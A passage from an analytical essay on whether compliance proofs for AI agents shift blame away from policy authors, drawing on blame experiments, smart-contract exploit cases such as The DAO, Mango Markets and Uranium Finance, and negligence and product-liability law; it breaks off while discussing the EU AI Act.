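| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

An agent that provably follows a detailed policy most resembles the AI in the top row, where people mainly blamed the user who gave the instructions. But that user had ordered a crime. The fares department presumably meant no harm to stranded passengers, so it may get much less blame than the user's 87, even though it dictated what the agent did.

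In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a human hacked the accounts on an AI's detailed instructions. The human received a blame score of 87, compared with 47 for the AI in the same position. People evidently treat obedience as a better excuse for a machine than for a person. But *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), an earlier study of military strikes, found that people less readily see artificial agents as part of social structures and the justifications that go with them. An AI may therefore be excused less than a soldier for acting under a legitimate authority, even if it is excused more for having had no choice.

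When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants gave the developer a blame score of around 80. Blame on the user fell, but blame on the AI barely changed. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that people will forget the humans behind an autonomous system. However, the developer had either ignored the results of safety tests or failed to run any. Without a version in which the developer was careful, we can't tell how much of the score was for negligence and how much for having built the AI.

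A further experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This lowered blame on the user from 50 to 28 when the AI had chosen the means, but made little difference when the user had dictated them. An agent with compliance proofs has even more components, including a monitor and a proof checker. Listing them all in an incident report could make the humans involved seem less important, though perhaps not if the report also shows that a person wrote the rule.

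How a company presents its agent might have a similar effect. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments by Joo in which people who thought an AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more and held the humans involved less accountable.

The closest thing to a measurement of blame for a bad policy comes from an experiment with 520 people in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026). In its scenario, an AI triage system mistakenly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. The experiment varied whether the system reliably responded to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and whether at least one person understood the system's abilities, limits and likely effects.

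When the system failed these conditions, participants put more blame on the hospital's IT staff, who had designed it, and on the board, which had commissioned it. A system that responds to the wrong reasons is much like an agent with a flawed specification, so people apparently do blame those who set up such a machine. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The two conditions also changed together, so the result may partly reflect anger that nobody understood the system.

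*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports that when drivers and soldiers were less involved in a harm, or didn't know about the programming that led to it, people blamed them less and blamed manufacturers and company executives more.

Blame may depend more on whether people can see the rule than on whether they know the machine obeyed it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. Attaching a simple explanation to an AI's decision had no effect on how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users. But when the explanation revealed that the decision depended on something like race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more. The stranded passenger might likewise be angrier at a notice that quotes the clause than at one that only says "compliant".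 An airline that publishes its proofs but keeps its policy secret would then be shielding its fares department from blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little to do with the policy. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

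One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. No gauge in the control room showed this, and a misleading reading led the operators to conclude that there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

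Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the designers had given them poor information, and the managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor. Elish chose the case to explain the idea, so it can't show how often operators take the blame for other people's decisions.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) asked people eligible for jury service about a car crash and a racially biased bail decision. In both cases, a machine had handed control to a human. Participants put most of the fault on the human, even when that person had almost no chance of performing well. When a human handed over to another human, participants divided the fault equally. They also assigned more fault to parties they saw as more capable of moral judgement, which would explain why they blamed the machine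 less. Teaching participants how difficult handovers are partly corrected the bias.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports a similar result from almost 5,000 people, who blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both had made mistakes.

The effect also appears in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. A bank employee and a partner process loans together and do something harmful, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group, but it isn't clear who made the mistake. Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did this even when asked to imagine being the employee.

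Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to autonomy, because participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. A compliance proof makes an agent look even less free, so people might hold the human working with it even more responsible. The proof would also remove some of the uncertainty about who made the mistake, which was a condition all four studies depended on. The team didn't register its predictions in advance, and every scenario involved bank loans, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unclear.

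"More blame on the human" is ambiguous because the human in these experiments was a driver or a loan officer, not someone who wrote a policy. At the airline, that person would be the clerk who closed the complaint. If people behave as they did in the experiments, they could blame the clerk for the fares department's mistake.

In the triage scenario, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system was badly designed, but they blamed the nurse who operated it no less. In an earlier experiment with 260 people and the same scenario, it made little difference to blame whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only had to step in when necessary. A clerk who could have opened the complaint file but had no duty to do so might therefore get as much blame as one who approved the refusal.

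### How close the experiments come to a compliance proof

To predict the effect of a compliance proof, an experiment should vary whether the agent followed its rules and measure how much people blame whoever wrote those rules. None of these experiments fully does both.

| Experiment | Did rule-following vary? | Did it measure blame on those who set the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues | Yes | No, only on the two agents |
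| Kadous and Mercer | Yes | No, only on auditors subject to the rules |
| Feier and colleagues | No | No, only on people who chose a delegate |
| Köbis and colleagues | No | No, it measured honesty |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | In part, through the deployer |
| Carro and Lagnado | In part: the AI either obeyed detailed instructions or chose its own means | In part, through the user and the developer |
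| *In the loop, out of sync* | No, but the quality of the design did | In part, through the IT staff and the board |
| Avery | No | In part, through the developers and the company |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | No | No, only on the employee |

Carro and Lagnado's top row and the triage experiment are the best available evidence on how a proof would affect blame. Together they suggest that people will blame the agent less if it obeyed detailed instructions, and will blame whoever wrote a bad policy somewhat more if they learn what was wrong with it. The experiments that vary only whether an agent is human or machine are of little use here, because the airline's agent is a machine with or without a proof.

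That is mildly reassuring, but in both cases the researchers told participants plainly what had gone wrong. A real passenger might learn only that the refusal followed the rules. The auditing experiment would then be more relevant, and its result is more worrying because jurors gave real protection from blame to people who could point to a rule.

### Deserved and undeserved relief

A proof that lowers blame isn't necessarily misleading anyone, because some people deserve less blame once they can show that the agent obeyed.

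| Party | What would justify less blame | Does the compliance proof show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who built the enforcement software | The agent kept to its specification | Yes |
| People who translated the policy into formulas | The formulas match the policy | No |
| Clerk who closed the complaint | The clerk had no power to override the clause | No, though a job description might |
| Fares department | It tested the clause with care and couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem | No |
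| The airline's managers | They appointed a policy owner and acted on earlier complaints | No |

The proof would be equally valid whether the fares department had tested the clause for months or written it in five minutes, so it gives people no reason to blame the department less. Records of the testing could justify less blame, and a department that did the testing should keep them.

Feier and colleagues made their algorithm exactly as accurate as the participants, so choosing it was no more careful than choosing a person, and accuracy can't explain any extra leniency towards those who delegated to it. It is harder to judge whether the auditors deserve leniency. Someone who meets a precise standard set by others has a fair claim to some protection, because setting the standard wasn't their job. Following industry practice is a weaker excuse, since a whole industry can be careless. In a moral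 crumple zone, the operator doesn't deserve blame for more than they could have prevented, even if they made a real mistake.

An experiment could separate a deserved reduction in blame from an undeserved one by giving three groups the story of the stranded passenger, with the same badly written clause in each version. The first group is not told whether the agent obeyed. The second is told that engineers read the agent's log and confirmed that it obeyed. The third is told the same and sees a valid compliance proof. Everyone then rates each party's blame from 0 to 100.

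Once participants learn that the agent followed its rules, they should blame the engineers less and the fares department at least as much as before. The key comparison is between participants who hear only about the log and those who also see the proof. Both versions describe the same clause, written with the same care, so if participants who see the proof blame the fares department less, the reduction is undeserved.

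The ratings in Carro and Lagnado's first study had standard deviations of roughly 24 to 35 points. With a value of 30, detecting a 10-point drop with 80% power at 5% significance requires

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 10² ≈ 142

people in each group. A 5-point drop would need about 565. A fourth group could see the proof together with the full text of the clause, to test whether people blame the fares department more when they can read what it wrote.

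## Judging disputes in which the code did what it said

Courts do not yet seem to have judged a case in which an AI agent had a compliance proof. The longest record of people arguing that "the rules allowed it" comes from smart contracts. These are programs that hold and move assets according to their code, without a person approving each transfer. They run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Nobody has to prove that a smart contract followed its code, because those computers reject any other result. When someone drains a contract of its assets, both sides usually agree on what the code did and argue about what follows from that.

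The people who raise this defence are mostly outsiders who took advantage of the rules. In the airline example, their counterpart is Ivan Rossi, who changed his flights by upgrading, not the fares department that wrote the policy. The cases are therefore better evidence about who may keep the gains from a flawed specification than about who is accountable for writing it.

### "Code is law"

The phrase "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's 1999 book, *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He argued that software controls what people can do online much as laws do, so the public should care who writes it. He did not claim that whatever software permits is right.

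Some blockchain enthusiasts later turned the phrase into that claim. They hold that anyone who uses a smart contract accepts its code as the whole agreement, so a person who gets money out of it by valid transactions is entitled to the money. A serious argument for this view is that smart contracts let strangers trade without trusting each other or any court, and they lose that advantage if a judge can later decide that the code should have done something else.

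But few users read the code, and those who do can miss what it allows, as experts did for years with Zcash's Orchard circuit. The slogan also makes the code both the specification and the intent, which rules out a flawed specification by definition.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. In spring 2016 investors put in ether worth about $150 million and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. According to the fund's website, the code set the terms and no other document could add to them.

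An investor who disagreed with the majority could "split", which meant taking a share of the ether into a new fund. The function that did this worked in the following order:

1. Calculate the investor's share from their token balance.
2. Move that much ether to the new fund.
3. Pay the investor any rewards they are owed.
4. Set their token balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can make that contract run. On 17 June 2016 an attacker joined the split through a contract that responded to the payment in step 3 by calling the split function again. Step 4 had not happened yet, so the function found the old balance and moved the same share a second time. For an attacker whose tokens are worth 100 ether, the calls go like this:

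| Call | Balance on record when the call starts | Total ether moved |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second, made during step 3 of the first | 100 | 200 |
| Third, made during step 3 of the second | 100 | 300 |

With *n* nested calls, the attacker moves 100*n* ether before any call reaches step 4. If the function had set the balance to zero before paying the reward, the second call would have calculated a share of zero. The real attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, which was roughly a third of the fund and worth about $50 million at the time.

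A day later, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer called the flaw a "feature", said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether under the contract's terms, and threatened to sue anyone who took it back. The letter's digital signature was invalid, so it may have been a hoax. Its argument is stronger than it first seems, because the fund itself had told investors that nothing outside the code counted. But the fund's designers had presented splitting as a way to protect outvoted investors, and it is hard to believe that any investor had agreed to let one of them leave with everyone else's money.

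No court decided the point. The new fund's rules locked the ether for about four weeks, while Ethereum's users argued. On 20 July most of the network adopted a hard fork, a change to the shared software that breaks with the old version of the ledger. The fork moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused the change and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

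The fork shows that the code had authority only as long as enough people agreed to run it. It does not show that the attacker was wrong, since the majority might have been protecting its investments. Such forks are rare but still happen. After a theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, another network, Gnosis Chain, forked to recover $9 million, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

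### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

American prosecutors have since brought several people to court for exploiting such systems. Three of the cases reached juries in the same federal district in New York, each before a different judge.

Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts, lent users cryptocurrency against the value of their positions. It had its own token, MNGO, and a contract whose value followed the token's price. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* describes how Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts in October 2022 and took opposite positions in them, so that one would gain whatever the other lost. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which pushed up the price.

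Some invented numbers show why this worked. Suppose one account bets that the price of 100 million tokens will rise from 4 cents each. If the price reaches 54 cents, the account shows a gain of 100 million × $0.50 = $50 million, and Mango will lend against it. The other account has lost the same amount, but Eisenberg can abandon it once he has the loan. In the actual case, he also sold his MNGO so that the price fell, and borrowed against the other account. In total he took more than $100 million, nearly everything on the platform.

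In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called the case the Justice Department's first about manipulating an open cryptocurrency market (*Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*). In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions for two unrelated reasons.

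The court vacated the commodities convictions over venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a district connected to the crime. Eisenberg hadn't been in New York, and there was too little evidence that anything else important had happened there. WilmerHale notes that the court still found he had manipulated the price. Prosecutors could therefore bring those charges again elsewhere, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to do so.

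The judge acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing its recipient. Prosecutors argued that by pressing "borrow" Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was sound and that he would repay. The judge replied that the platform itself measured the collateral's market value, and that it neither prohibited manipulation nor required repayment. According to DL News, he wrote that the word on the button "could have been 'access collateral,' 'utilise assets,' or anything else".

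The government filed its appeal brief on 22 December 2025. It argues that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, and that Mango instructed borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid. It also argues that Mango's algorithm was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, since people controlled it and paused it after the theft. No ruling on the appeal seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so the acquittal still stands but may be overturned.

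The dispute over the user guide matters most for anyone who writes rules for an agent. The judge looked for rules and found almost none, but the prosecutors point to the guide, which explained in ordinary language what the code was for. If the appeal court accepts their argument, courts could use a statement of purpose outside the code to help decide what a user promised. Still, the government needs a statement by Eisenberg that he intended to repay, and a guide that tells borrowers to repay isn't quite that.

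### Spalletta and Uranium Finance

Uranium Finance was an exchange where users traded through pools, each holding two kinds of cryptocurrency. According to *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, a March 2026 press release from the same U.S. Attorney's Office, Jonathan Spalletta attacked it twice in April 2021. In the first attack, he repeatedly withdrew more rewards than he was due, taking about $1.4 million in all. He then wrote to someone, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it". In exchange for the rest of the money, Uranium let him keep about $386,000 as a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw. Prosecutors called this arrangement extortion.

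Twenty days after the first attack, he took about $53.3 million from 26 pools by exploiting an error in the rule on how much a trader could withdraw. Uranium had copied its code from another exchange, Uniswap, and changed a number in some places but not in one. A pool of this type is supposed to refuse any trade that lowers the product of its two balances. If *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the balances before a trade and *x* and *y* are those after it, the rule without fees is

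*x* · *y* ≥ *x*₀ · *y*₀

Uniswap's code multiplies each balance by 1,000 to avoid fractions. Uranium raised this to 10,000 for the new balances but left it at 1,000 for the old ones:

(10,000 · *x*)(10,000 · *y*) ≥ 1,000² · *x*₀ · *y*₀

which simplifies to

*x* · *y* ≥ *x*₀ · *y*₀ / 100

In a pool with 100 units of each currency, the proper rule requires a trader who wants 99 units of one to pay 9,900 units of the other, because 10,000 × 1 = 100 × 100. Under Uranium's rule, the trader can have them for practically nothing, because 100 × 1 = 10,000 / 100. The contract ran the check on every trade, and the trades passed. This is the same kind of mistake as the wrong constant in libcrux's specification, but it was in code that people used.

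Spalletta faced one count of computer fraud and one of money laundering, but not wire fraud. At a hearing in July 2026, he argued that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). At trial, his lawyers added another defence, telling the jury that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard" (Law360, *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*). In closing, they argued that the exchange had suffered no "damage". Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes this argument as aimed at the computer fraud charge.

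One part of the federal computer fraud law covers anyone who sends commands to a computer and so intentionally damages it without authorisation. "Damage" here includes impairing the integrity or availability of a system or its data. Spalletta could say that he had impaired nothing, since the contract worked exactly as written before and after his trades. The jury convicted him on 7 October 2026 after about two hours, Law360 reported in *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. McClallen (2026), in *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist That Funded Black Lotus*, adds that the trial before Judge Jed Rakoff lasted six days and that the verdict covered both counts.

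Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so we don't know what the jurors thought of the argument about the code. Spalletta's own messages calling what he did a "heist" probably hurt his defense. Eisenberg also lost before a jury, but the judge overturned that verdict more than a year later, so this one may not stand either.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made about $25 million in April 2023 at the expense of automated trading programs. Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every 12 seconds, and a computer called a validator proposes each block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets them accept blocks built by specialists. A relay passes on each block, but is meant to hide its contents until the validator has committed to it by signing its header,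 which is a short summary of the block.

The secrecy protects trading bots that look for large pending purchases. A bot buys the same token just before the purchase and sells just after it, at the higher price that the purchase has caused. The other trader pays more as a result, so the bots are not especially sympathetic victims. The brothers, who ran validators, turned the method against them:

1. They offered to buy tokens that few people trade, as bait, and the bots placed orders to buy first.
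2. When one of their validators had its turn, it signed a header with false entries in some fields, and a bug led the relay to reveal the block's contents too early.
3. They put together a different block, in which the bots still bought the tokens, but the brothers sold to them instead of buying.

The bots had paid $25 million for tokens that they could no longer sell for anything like that price.

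Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and three conspiracies: to commit wire fraud, to launder money and to receive stolen property. A jury deadlocked in November 2025. The following month, an industry group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), offered the court a brief supporting acquittal. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. They had sent the relay false information, but *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false fields had no effect on what the relay did, and a false statement isn't material if it could not have changed anything.

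*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes more of the ruling, in which Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's 'design'". Prosecutors had relied on the idea of an "honest validator", who would have followed that design. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group, had worried that this would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

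His worry is reasonable, because people should be able to find out what is criminal before they act, and "the spirit of the design" is a poor guide. But Toon's headline makes the ruling sound broader than it is. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying that the question was not whether the brothers' conduct "was right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She decided only whether the trial evidence could support the charges.

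### What the results turned on

| Case | What the rules allowed | Charges | Result so far | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg | Borrowing against collateral at whatever price the market showed | Commodities fraud, commodities manipulation, wire fraud | Jury convicted on all three; judge vacated the commodities convictions and acquitted on wire fraud; government appealed | Wrong venue for the commodities charges; no false statement for wire fraud |
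| Spalletta | Taking nearly all of one currency in a pool for almost nothing | Computer fraud, money laundering | Jury convicted on both | None, because juries don't give reasons |
| Peraire-Bueno | Seeing a block's contents early and replacing them | Wire fraud and three conspiracies | Jury deadlocked; judge acquitted | No material misrepresentation |

Following the code is not a general excuse, since Spalletta did not go free even though his trades satisfied the contract's check, just as Eisenberg's loans satisfied Mango's. But it can matter to the outcome, since the wire fraud charges failed. A simpler reading is that each offence has its own elements and the code bears on some of them. Wire fraud requires telling someone something false, while computer fraud involving damage does not. A defendant has little to lie about when a program requires no statements from its users and measures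 everything itself.

Three cases are a small sample, and they differ in much more than the charge. Spalletta had more damaging messages on record, and part of his defense was that he was not the person at the keyboard. His case also went to a jury, and the judge did not acquit him afterward. A different judge might well have been more receptive to the argument about the code.

The best evidence is therefore a comparison within Eisenberg's case, where the judge, conduct and code are the same. The wire fraud charge failed because the platform had no rules, but the same judge still found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. The manipulation convictions fell only because prosecutors had brought them in New York. The offences differ, but WilmerHale offers a further explanation. Mango's code could define what its own users should expect of each other, but the purchases that moved the price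 took place on other exchanges, whose users had never agreed to Mango's rules. Similarly, an airline's policy might settle what a passenger is owed under the ticket, but it can't authorise the airline's agent to harm somebody who never dealt with the airline.

Wire fraud is also hard to prove when no smart contract is involved. WilmerHale describes the case of Mark Johnson, a banker convicted by a jury over a currency trade for a client. An appeal court overturned the conviction after the Supreme Court rejected the theory behind it. In another case, a judge acquitted a trader, Bogucki, partly because the agreement between the parties disclaimed any duty of loyalty and the client had no good reason to rely on what he said. Neither man needed to argue that code is law, which makes it more likely that Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos benefited from the limits of the offence than from a special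 privilege for people who follow code.

Prosecutors may have drawn the same conclusion. Ten months after losing the Eisenberg verdict, they announced charges against Spalletta that did not include wire fraud. This is a guess based on the timing, and the facts may have suited computer fraud better.

The charge can't be the whole explanation, because both judges who acquitted also pointed to the absence of written rules. According to The Jerusalem Post, Clarke noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". A rule that no software enforces may therefore still matter in court. If MEV-Boost had required validators to accept terms of use that banned early peeking, signing up while intending to break them might have counted as a false promise, and the same charge could have ended differently.

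The juries seem to have cared less about these distinctions. One convicted Eisenberg, one convicted Spalletta, and one could not agree about the brothers. These outcomes seem to conflict with the experiment in which mock jurors protected auditors who met a precise standard. But jurors may see little in common between auditors who did what a rule required and defendants who found something the rules failed to prevent.

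### Who had examined the rules beforehand

The trials were about the people who exploited the rules. The courts did not have to decide whether the people who wrote the rules had been careful enough, which is what a policy owner would most like to know.

The DAO's designers had some warning. In May 2016 three researchers called for pausing the fund because of weaknesses in its voting rules. In early June programmers warned that a contract could be called again before it had updated a balance, and they found an example in The DAO's code for paying rewards. Stephan Tual of Slock.it, the company behind most of the code, replied on 12 June that no funds were at risk because there were no rewards to steal yet. Five days later the attacker used the same reward payment to repeat the split rather than to collect rewards.

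Tual's answer was correct for the theft he had in mind. He seems to have checked what the faulty step could pay out, but not what else could happen while it ran. A reviewer who started from a forbidden outcome, such as "an investor leaves with more than their share", would also have had to check the split function.

Uranium had the opposite problem, because many people had examined the code before Uranium changed it. Uniswap's version was among the most closely studied programs in the field, but those studies covered a version of the check whose constants matched. It would have been nearly true to tell a customer that the exchange used well-tested code. Uranium could have exposed the error by testing whether its code rejected one small trade at a wildly unfair price. It also had twenty days after the earlier theft to recheck all its contracts, but the mistake remained.

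Balancer is the strongest warning against relying on the number of reviews. Several security firms had audited its contracts, some of them repeatedly, before a thief exploited a rounding flaw to take more than $100 million in November 2025. Some of Balancer's pools multiply token amounts by an exchange rate and drop the fraction, which favours the trader in one type of trade.

At a rate of 1.05, a trade of 19 units should scale to 19.95, but the pool rounds this down to 19, an error of almost 5%. On a trade of about 1,000,000 units, the rounding error is still less than one unit. The units are so small that the error is negligible in ordinary trades. The thief first reduced the pool's balances to a few units, then made many tiny trades within a single transaction. The accumulated errors lowered the calculated value of the pool's shares, so the thief could buy them for less than they were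 worth and exchange them for the real assets.

An auditor who noticed the rounding could reasonably have called it harmless, since it was harmless at any balance a normal pool would hold. To see the danger, the auditor had to consider it together with two other permitted actions, emptying the pool and trading repeatedly. People reading code line by line tend to miss such combinations, which a search over sequences of actions can find. The audits may still have removed many worse errors. There is no evidence that the list of audits made later reviewers less careful, though it probably reassured some depositors.

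In April 2026, a thief stole tokens from a contract at KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by deposits of ether. The contract worked as designed. It released tokens once an outside service, called a verifier, had confirmed a message from another blockchain, and it relied on a single verifier. That verifier confirmed a false message, so the contract released the tokens. A perfect audit of the contract might therefore have found nothing to correct.

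Requiring two verifiers would help only as far as they fail separately. If *q* is the chance that a thief can deceive a given verifier in a year, and *β* is the share of those deceptions that would fool both, for example because they read the same data, then

chance of deceiving both = *q* × (*β* + (1 − *β*) × *q*)

If *q* = 1% and the two have nothing in common, the chance that both are fooled is 0.01%. If 30% of deceptions would fool both, the chance is about 0.31%, or about thirty times as high. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose refunds depend on one booking database, or on two that copy from each other.

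Under the earlier classification, KelpDAO's flaw was a false assumption and Uranium's was a wrong formula. A compliance proof would have been valid in both cases. KelpDAO's reviewers needed to ask who could make the verifier give a false result, which they could not have learned by reading the contract.

### "Spec is law"

Balancer's loss prompted Daejun Park, who works on security at the investment firm a16z crypto, to argue in late 2025 that the industry should move from the old slogan "code is law" to "spec is law". Park thought too much security work consisted of looking for familiar kinds of bug. Park proposed that developers instead state the properties that the whole system must always have, such as that nobody can withdraw more than they own, and try to prove them before launch, with AI helping to write the proofs. Developers would then build the same properties into the contract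 as checks on every transaction, so that it cancels any that would break one.

This is runtime enforcement applied to smart contracts. It has an advantage over hunting for bugs because the check doesn't depend on knowing how an attack works. Park claims that almost every theft so far would have set off such a check. The cases above allow a rough test of that claim.

| Case | A property that should always hold | Would checking it have stopped the loss? |
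|---|---|---|
| The DAO | No investor takes out more than their share | Yes |
| Balancer | Trades never lower the value behind each pool share | Yes, if the allowance for rounding is right |
| Uranium | The product of the two balances never falls | The contract already checked this, with the wrong constant |
| Mango Markets | No loan exceeds the market value of its collateral | No, because it held when Eisenberg borrowed |
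| KelpDAO | Tokens released never exceed those locked on the other blockchain | Not by the contract alone, because it can't see the other blockchain |

The DAO and Balancer cases support Park, but Balancer's check would have needed some care because it must allow the tiny rounding losses that honest trades also cause. A developer might allow a loss of one unit per trade, which sounds negligible, but the 19-unit trade above would then pass because it loses only 0.95 units. An allowance of one part in a million would have blocked it.

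The other rows illustrate the main objection to the proposal, which is that it moves the error into the specification. Uranium is the clearest example. Its contract tested a property of the whole pool on every trade, as Park recommends, but the property was written incorrectly, which let the thief through. For Mango, someone would have had to think of a different property, perhaps one that used an average price over several days. That would have made Eisenberg's scheme much more expensive, but the platform would also have lent honest users the wrong amount whenever prices really did change quickly. The choice between these properties depends on what the platform is for, which cannot be settled by proof.

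Park could fairly answer that errors are easier to find in a few short properties than in thousands of lines of code. Investors can also read a property such as "no investor takes out more than their share" and object to it. I would expect fewer thefts if developers followed the advice, and nothing in these cases suggests otherwise.

The word "law" is harder to defend. If a contract cancels every transaction that breaks the specification, then every transaction that goes through has met it, including every successful theft. A thief could repeat the claim in the letter about The DAO and add a proof of compliance. Park's proposal is about engineering and doesn't say that such a thief should keep the money. But The DAO's website said that nothing outside the code counted, and a platform that says the same about its specification gives up its grounds for objecting when the specification turns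 out to be wrong.

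## Assigning responsibility before deployment

Courts and legislatures decide who is legally responsible for harm, and a company can't change that by declaring its specification to be law. The weight that courts and legislatures give to a compliance proof affects whether the company has a legal reason to examine its policy. If a valid proof were a complete defence, an airline would gain nothing in court by checking whether its rules were sound. The best guide to how judges might treat such a proof is how they treat companies that followed a standard.

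### Evidence of care, but seldom conclusive

In the leading American case, two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm and other tugs had sheltered from it, but these two had no working receiver. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed the custom of the trade. An appeal court still held the tugs unseaworthy in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

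American courts also generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the company careless because a statute usually sets a minimum. An airline's own policy should carry less weight than a statute or an industry standard, since no legislature or industry body wrote it. Proof that the agent followed the policy might even help the claimant, who could then point to the clause that caused the harm instead of arguing about malfunctions.

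In 1947, in another case about a barge, Hand put the test for negligence as a formula. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an airline's policy has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost customers $2 million. A thorough review costs $50,000 and has a 60% chance of finding the flaw. The review prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × $2 million = $120,000, which is more than it costs, so an airline that skips it fails Hand's test. The lack of working radios counted against the tug owner partly because radios were cheap, and some policy testing, such as LeetProof's random tests, takes only minutes.

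Real juries may be more lenient than the doctrine, as mock jurors were towards auditors who met a precise standard. Negligence also matters mainly when someone suffers injury or property damage. A passenger who was refused $50 would more likely sue under the ticket's terms or a consumer law, and the court would ask what the airline owed, regardless of its internal policy.

### When compliance is a defence

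In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter's copilot had drowned after a crash at sea. His family argued that the escape hatch opened outwards and so couldn't open against the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
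3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

A compliance proof could help with the second condition. The first requires someone else to have approved the specification, and the third means a contractor can't profit from keeping quiet about a flaw.

American law on medical devices makes a similar distinction. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared only as equivalent to an older device. In 2008 it blocked state-law claims over the design of a heart catheter because the agency had given the catheter full premarket approval. The agency spent about 1,200 hours on an average full review and about 20 on an equivalence check. A compliance proof is more like the equivalence check, because it shows that an agent matches its policy without showing that either is safe.

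Since 1957, English doctors have been able to defend themselves against negligence claims by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice they followed. Since 1997, judges have been able to reject this defence if the practice has no logical basis. EU product liability law also protects manufacturers when a legal requirement caused the defect.

In each of these cases, someone other than the defendant had set or accepted the rule. An airline that writes its own policy, formalises it and proves compliance with the formal version has no such outside approval.

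### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives legal force to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system conforming to such a standard meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. Public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

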